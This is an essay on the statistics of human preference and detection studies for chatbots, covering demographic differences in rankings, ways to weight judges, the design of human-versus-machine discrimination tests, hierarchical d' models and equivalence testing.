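If young and old people ranked systems in a different order, a difference in precision could not explain it, because precision only makes the same preferences stronger or weaker. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest such comparison. It recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, who talked to two of 28 models at once for at least three turns and then chose the better one.

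A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first among them in both countries.

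Some movement in rank is inevitable, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should affect the ethnic and political groups too, and their ranks moved only about half as much, so the age difference is probably real. It could still come from topics rather than taste, because people chose their own topics and older people may have asked about things that other models handle better.

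Petrova and colleagues cite PRISM, a 2024 dataset of individual and multicultural feedback on language models, as evidence that safety training needs preferences from diverse groups. Other studies found much smaller group differences. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), where people compared marketing ideas, rankings were broadly the same for all age groups from 25 to 64. Larger shifts appeared only in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations, where chance could explain them. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports that rankings by age, gender and political group all closely matched the overall ranking of persuasiveness, although individual raters often disagreed about particular items.

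Groups can produce similar rankings even when tastes differ within each group, and only data on individuals can show those differences. For example, if 40% of people in every age group like short answers, all the groups will produce the same ranking, even though many of their members would prefer a different one.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes, then compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings used Elo ratings and 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences.

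Noise could explain most of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect correlation. The users made 59 queries on average, so each saw a typical model only about six times. Even if everyone had the same taste, a personal ranking from so few votes would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the overall ranking, and less for users with fewer votes. This is a rough estimate, which assumes the models' scores were as spread out as in the equal-weight ranking by Xu and colleagues.

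The 0.43 and the 0.04 came from the same votes, so taste can't explain the difference between them. The Bradley-Terry estimates probably became unstable, because a model that wins or loses all of its few votes gets an infinitely high or low score. A fairer test of Gârbacea and colleagues' conclusion would be whether half of a user's votes predict the other half better than other people's votes do.

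### Down-weight unusual judges or keep them?

Xie and colleagues argue for giving less weight to less precise judges. They write that couriers disagree about how hard a delivery route is because they differ in expertise, not taste. They prove that if judges share the same underlying scores and differ only in precision, a model that estimates each judge's precision gives more accurate scores than one that treats all judges alike.

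In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping minority preferences visible. In their example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Bradley-Terry ranks the models in the majority's order, so a user in the minority who tries the top three gets the three they like least.

The same pairwise results could come from a population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley-Terry gives both populations the same ranking, but in this one the top three include everyone's favourite. To distinguish the populations, a leaderboard has to record which votes came from the same judge.

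Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule called local stability. For every k, at most 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside the top k to all the models in the top k. In the example, the majority's ranking breaks this rule because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Moving f to second place fixes this.

| Method | Ranking | Users whose favourite is in the top three |
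|---|---|---|
| All votes equal | a, b, c, d, e, f | 60% |
| Precision for each judge | a, b, c, d, e, f | 60% |
| Local stability | a, f, b, c, d, e | 100% |

The precision model keeps the majority's order but makes the majority's preference look unanimous. The minority's votes always contradict the shared ranking, so the best non-negative precision for those judges is zero, which treats their votes as coin tosses. The estimated win rate of a over f among the remaining judges then rises from 60% to 100%.

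If the 40% were tossing coins, down-weighting their votes would be right. Model a would beat f in 80% of all votes, and ignoring the coin tosses would restore the 100% found among people who had read the answers. Repeated votes make it easy to tell coin-tossers from judges with a firm minority taste, because coin-tossers make the same choice again half the time and the others nearly always do.

The precision model assumes that all judges share a single set of scores, so it treats their disagreements as noise. That doesn't fit well with the differences in chatbot rankings between age groups. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that users never contradict themselves, so they attribute disagreements to taste, but this doesn't fit well with the finding that people repeat only 68% of their choices.

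Representing minority preferences also has drawbacks. The method needs roughly k comparisons from each user to guarantee a fair top k, and most Arena users have provided too few for even a top three. It would also protect organised groups, so a company that controlled more than a third of the voters could push its own model into the top three.

Giving less weight to judges who disagree with the majority makes most sense when the question has a right answer, such as whether a piece of code works. A leaderboard that helps people choose a chatbot should also report the preferences of a consistent minority. Repeated votes can show that such a minority exists, but not how high its favourite should rank.

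## How should a study be designed to separate judge from machine?

Suppose a company has a new chatbot that answers customers' questions. The company wants to know whether customers can tell the chatbot's answers from those of its staff, and whether they prefer the new chatbot's answers to the old one's.

The company collects 200 real questions. It gets four answers to each: one from a member of staff, one from the new chatbot, one from the old chatbot and one from a very simple program. It then recruits 100 judges, who each read 48 answers one at a time, all to different questions. About 24 of these answers come from staff and about eight from each machine.

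Because every judge reads answers from every source, a difference in pass rate between the two chatbots can't come from one being assigned more lenient judges. About 12 judges read each staff answer and about four read each machine answer, so the company can tell an unusual answer from an unusual judge. If the company adds a second condition, such as a limit of 50 words, it also needs staff answers of that length. Without them, it can't measure a hit rate for the new condition, and a higher pass rate could mean only that judges are more inclined to label short texts "human".

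The judges know that each answer has a 50% chance of coming from a person. The software randomizes the source of each answer separately, because judges who knew that exactly 24 of the 48 answers were human could keep count and adjust their last few verdicts.

The base rate is harder to keep constant in a live test. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of 6,845 games because the interrogator had met a machine in each of the last three games. This often happened because no other person was online. Players' comments suggested that they had come to expect machines. Scheduling sessions so that enough people are always online avoids this problem.

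Judges answer on a four-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely machine", which gives three points on the ROC curve. The simple program has the same role as ELIZA in the Turing tests. Judges who can't recognise it as a machine probably aren't reading what they rate.

A separate group of judges compares the two chatbots' answers, because trying to spot machines may change which answers people prefer. For each question, half of these judges see the new chatbot's answer first and half see it second. Each judge sees a few pairs again later in the session with the order swapped, to show how consistent their choices are. The judges see no author labels, unless the company wants to assign labels at random and measure their effect.

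### Who are the humans?

The human texts affect d' as much as the machine texts do, but studies often describe them in a single sentence. If the staff in the example write in a hurry at the end of a shift, their answers may be hard to tell from a chatbot's. If they know about the test and want to prove that a machine can't replace them, they may add jokes and personal stories, which will raise d' even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

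A study's results can depend on its choice of writers, including their motives. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available to help. Twelve first read that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs of texts, each with one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time (d' = 0.15).

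Tabach reports a p-value of 0.0002 against chance, but this treats all 1,999 votes as independent, and Tabach acknowledges that they are not. Individual texts won between 30% and 76% of their comparisons, with a standard deviation of roughly 12 points, judging from the published rates. With only 18 texts by unwarned writers and 23 by warned ones, this variation gives the 54.1% a standard error of about 3.5 points, or nearly 5 if two texts by the same writer tend to do equally well. Treating the votes as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points. By this estimate, the result is compatible with 50%, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warning made texts seem more human.

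It does show that results depend heavily on the individual writer. The two texts by one warned writer, who never used the chatbot, won 72% and 76% of their comparisons (d' of 0.8 and 1.0). Without this writer, the overall figure falls from 54.1% to 52.1%. A text by another warned writer won only 30% (d' of −0.7). A study with only a few human writers could get almost any result in this range.

Neither group in the experiment is a clean human control. In 35 of the 41 texts, most of the wording matched a chatbot reply, and many writers had pasted a reply almost unchanged. They were allowed to do this, so we can't infer how often people would use a chatbot against the rules. But if a quarter of the "human" texts in a study secretly came from the machine, unbiased judges with a true d' of 1 would seem to have a d' of 0.74. Researchers can reduce this risk by using texts from before chatbots existed,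 or by watching people write and blocking pasting.

The right instructions for human writers depend on the question. A company that wants to know whether customers would notice a change from staff to chatbot should use ordinary staff answers, ideally from its archive. If it wants to know whether the chatbot can imitate a person who is trying to seem human, it should pay the writers a bonus for each "human" verdict. Jones and Bergen warn that their 2023 test may have underestimated people and overestimated AI, because nobody received an incentive and some human witnesses pretended to be machines. If the budget allows, a study can include both kinds of human text and report d' for each.

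### A model with judges and texts

The basic formulas turn two rates into one d' and one criterion. A hierarchical model keeps every verdict separate and estimates how much judges and texts differ. For one judge and one text, it gives

P("human") = Φ(−k_judge + d_judge,system · isHuman + text effect)

The terms inside the brackets are:

- **k_judge** is the judge's criterion, measured from the machine's mean. A judge with a high k needs a lot of evidence before saying "human".
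- **isHuman** is 1 if a person wrote the text and 0 if a machine did.
- **d_judge,system** is this judge's d' for this machine. It counts only when isHuman is 1, because it is the distance from the machine's mean to the people's mean.
- **The text effect** is how much more human this text seems than the average text from the same source. It is the same for all judges.

Suppose a judge has a k of 0.5 and a d of 1.2. For an average machine text, the chance of a "human" verdict is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. For an average human text, it is Φ(−0.5 + 1.2) = Φ(0.7), or 76%. If a machine text is unusually lively and has a text effect of 0.6, the chance rises to Φ(−0.5 + 0.6) = Φ(0.1), or 54%.

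To get the usual criterion c, which starts from the midpoint between the two means, we subtract half of d:

c = k − d/2

For this judge, c is −0.1. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) explains the model for studies of lying. It codes the two kinds of statement as −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1, which gives c directly.

If several machines share the same human texts, as in the company's study, k also needs a separate value for each machine. In the 2024 two-party test by Jones and Bergen, the same cut-off was 0.10 below GPT-4's mean but 0.77 above ELIZA's.

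In the model, k, d and the text effects each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation estimated from the data. They can be separated because each affects the verdicts differently. A judge with a low k says "human" more often about everything. A judge with a high d says it more often about human texts than about machine texts. A text with a high text effect gets more "human" verdicts from all its judges. This works only if each judge reads several texts of both kinds and several judges read each text. With one verdict per judge, differences in k look like ordinary noise.

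The notebook that accompanies the tutorial, *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023), applies the model to artificial data that imitate a real experiment. In these data, 106 people each judged 20 true and 20 false statements on video. The people differed much less in how readily they said "lie" (the criterion, with a standard deviation of 0.13) than the statements differed in how false they seemed (0.58). The standard deviation for sensitivity was 0.34.

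Average d' was about zero in both the old and the new analysis, but the new estimate was much less certain. When Vuorre and Zloteanu calculated d' for each person and averaged the results, the 95% confidence interval was −0.09 to 0.10. When the model also allowed for differences between statements, the interval was −0.37 to 0.36.

Almost all of the new interval's width comes from having only 20 statements of each kind. The average of 20 statements has a standard error of 0.58/√20, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.58 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.18. Multiplying by 1.96 gives ±0.36. Recruiting 1,000 more judges would hardly narrow the interval, but using 80 statements of each kind would halve it. The earlier, narrower interval is correct only for a claim about those 40 statements.

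The same calculation helps plan the company's study. The table assumes that answers vary as much as these statements did, and that judges' true sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.5, as it did among the participants in Chein and colleagues' study.

| Source of uncertainty in the new chatbot's d' | 20 answers per source | 200 answers per source |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of verdicts (2,400 on staff, 800 on the chatbot) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
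| Differences between 100 judges | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Differences between answers | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Total standard error | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Each total is the square root of the summed squares. With 200 answers per source, the 95% interval is d' ± 0.18. With 20, it widens to ± 0.39, although the company pays for the same number of verdicts.

The hierarchical model also avoids the reduction in d' that pooling causes. With the standard deviations from the notebook, its d' is √(1 + 0.58² + 0.13²), or about 1.16, times the pooled d'. A comparison with an older study should therefore use the same method for both studies.

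Adding more texts also doesn't strengthen a claim about models in general. For such claims, *Represented but misread* counts model families, not texts, as the independent cases. The company tests one version of its chatbot with one prompt, so its result applies only to that combination.

### Judges who make no mistakes

A judge who calls all 24 staff answers human has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d' can't be calculated from that judge's verdicts alone. The hierarchical model still gives a finite estimate because it combines the judge's verdicts with an estimate of what is plausible based on the other judges. The fewer verdicts a judge has given, the more weight the model gives to the other judges.

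Researchers who do calculate d' judge by judge need a correction. The log-linear rule (add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total) turns 24 hits out of 24 into a rate of 24.5/25 = 0.98, with a z of 2.05. In simulations, Hautus found this rule usually less biased than the one that changes only rates of 0 and 1. Its bias was always towards underestimating d', while the other rule's bias could go either way.

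With few texts, the size of the error depends on the judge's criterion. The next table gives the average d' that the log-linear rule would produce for three judges who all have a true d' of 1 and read ten texts of each kind.

| Criterion (c) | People judged human | Machines judged human | Average estimate of d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 0.98 |
| −1 | 93% | 69% | 0.85 |
| −1.5 | 98% | 84% | 0.60 |

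A lenient judge therefore seems less able than an unbiased one, which is the confusion d' is supposed to prevent. The other rule has the same weakness. In one of Hautus's simulations, an observer with a true d' of 1 said "yes" to 95% of the noise trials. The average estimate of d' was 0.56 after 100 trials and 0.95 after 400.

The log-linear correction can even produce a rate when there are no data. Jones and Bergen applied it to each player in the 2023 test, although 47% of participants had played only one game. For a player who met one machine and recognised it, the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/2, or 25%. The player met no people, so the hit rate of 0.5/1, or 50%, comes entirely from the correction. The resulting d' of 0.67 looks like a measurement of how well this player can tell machines from people.

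Hautus points out that confidence ratings reduce the need for corrections. Even a judge who calls every staff answer human will probably call some of them only "possibly human", so the stricter cut-off gives a rate below 1. If a category is still empty, researchers can merge it with its neighbour.

### How to show that there is no difference

Suppose the company collects 100 preference votes and the new chatbot wins 51 of them. This isn't significantly different from 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 61%, so one chatbot could still be clearly better. If a study is small enough, no difference between two systems will be statistically significant.

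Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result. Jones and Bergen (2024) note that accuracy in a Turing test could be indistinguishable from chance because participants were guessing or because the experiment was too small. They argue that participants were not guessing, because interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human were 73% confident on average. But people can be confident about a guess, and their confidence doesn't rule out that the study was too small.

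A study can show that a difference is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. The standard method, which Lakens explains, is to run two one-sided tests. The company first decides which win rates count as practically equal, say 45% to 55%. It then tests whether the true win rate is above 45% and whether it is below 55%. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the company can conclude that the chatbots are equivalent within 5 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

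We can work out how many votes this takes. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed win rate. If the true win rate is 50% and the company wants an 80% chance of success, it can accept a 10% chance that the interval crosses the upper limit and a 10% chance that it crosses the lower one. That requires another 1.282 standard errors of room on each side. The 5 points must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 1.71 points. A single vote has a standard deviation of 50 points, which gives

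n = (50/1.71)² ≈ 860 independent votes

This is half the 1,713 per group that Lakens lists for comparing two groups with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations.

Votes by the same judge are usually not independent. If each judge gives m votes and any two of them have a correlation of r, the number of votes has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) · r

With four votes per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3. The company then needs about 1,110 votes from about 280 judges.

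The study also needs enough questions. Suppose the new chatbot's chance of winning varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 40 questions, this variation alone gives the win rate a standard error of 10/√40 = 1.6 points, nearly all of the 1.71 allowed. With 200 questions, it contributes only 0.7 points, and about 1,300 votes are enough. These numbers assume that the true win rate is exactly 50%. If it is 52%, the study would need about 1,720 votes even if they were all independent, because the upper limit is only 3 points away.

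### Equivalent to what?

An equivalence test should check whether d' is close enough to zero, rather than whether the machine's pass rate is close enough to 50%. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed 49.7% of 855 games. If we treat the games as independent, the 90% confidence interval is 46.9% to 52.5%, so the pass rate was equivalent to 50% within 5 points. But people passed 66% of the time, which gives a d' of 0.42.

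Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *BEAGLE*, did test equivalence in d'. Their software, also called BEAGLE, imitates students learning to program, including their mistakes and repeated attempts. In 852 judgments of whether a record of work came from a real student or from BEAGLE, 71 people were right 52.8% of the time. Their d' was 0.15 (standard error 0.087), within the equivalence margin of ±0.3 (p = 0.038).

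A margin of 0.3 means that unbiased judges could be right up to 56% of the time, which seems reasonable for many purposes. However, the standard error is about the size expected from 852 verdicts if the choice of student records added no uncertainty. The real records came from a pilot study with 13 sessions. If records vary as much as the video statements did, using 13 of each kind would alone give a standard error of 0.58 × √(2/13) = 0.23. The result therefore supports equivalence for these records, but probably not for student work in general.

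Researchers should choose the margin based on the purpose of the study, before they see the data. Zloteanu and Vuorre use ±0.1 in d' as an example, which they call arbitrary, and find that their estimates are too uncertain to support a strong claim in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether smaller versions of a model perform as well as the original, also requires a margin declared in advance.

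A study without such a margin can report the smallest one that its data support:

smallest margin = |estimate| + 1.645 × standard error

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes this approach because it had more than 11,000 trials, enough to make even a trivial effect significant. For GPT-4 in the 2024 Turing test, d' was 0.34 with a standard error of about 0.18, so the smallest margin is 0.64. The data therefore rule out a d' above 0.64, which is a much weaker claim than "people cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human".

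*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against calling such a result equivalence, since almost any data will support equivalence if the margin is wide enough. In one of its replications, the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations), but the data ruled out only effects of 0.43 or more. The paper treats this result as inconclusive.

Jones and Bergen suggest another solution, which is to include weak machines to show that the experiment can detect differences. But weak machines show only that it can detect large ones. With 100 games per witness, the 2024 test was very unlikely to miss ELIZA's d' of 1.21, but it could easily have missed a d' of 0.25. It would be better to add a second machine that earlier tests have found to be slightly but reliably different from people. The company's old chatbot could be that machine.

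### What to report

Researchers should also decide before the analysis which data to leave out. In Tabach's experiment, leaving out answers given in under 12 seconds raises the warned writers' share from 54.1% to 56.5%, while leaving out the writer who didn't use the chatbot lowers it to 52.1%. Either choice is defensible, so readers need to see both results.

A report on a study like the company's should include:

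- the number of "human" and "machine" verdicts for each source at each confidence level, and preferably every verdict with codes for the judge and the text;
- d' and c with their confidence intervals, the formula, the answer that counts as positive, and any correction for rates of 0 and 1;
- who wrote the human texts, what they were told and paid, and whether they could have used AI;
- each machine's version and prompt, and the number of different texts from each source;
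- the true share of human texts and what judges were told about it;
- how much judges and texts differed, as well as the averages;
- for preferences, the votes for each order of presentation, with ties listed separately;
- the result for the weak machine;
- the equivalence margin and when the researchers chose it;
- the rules for leaving out data, and the results without them.
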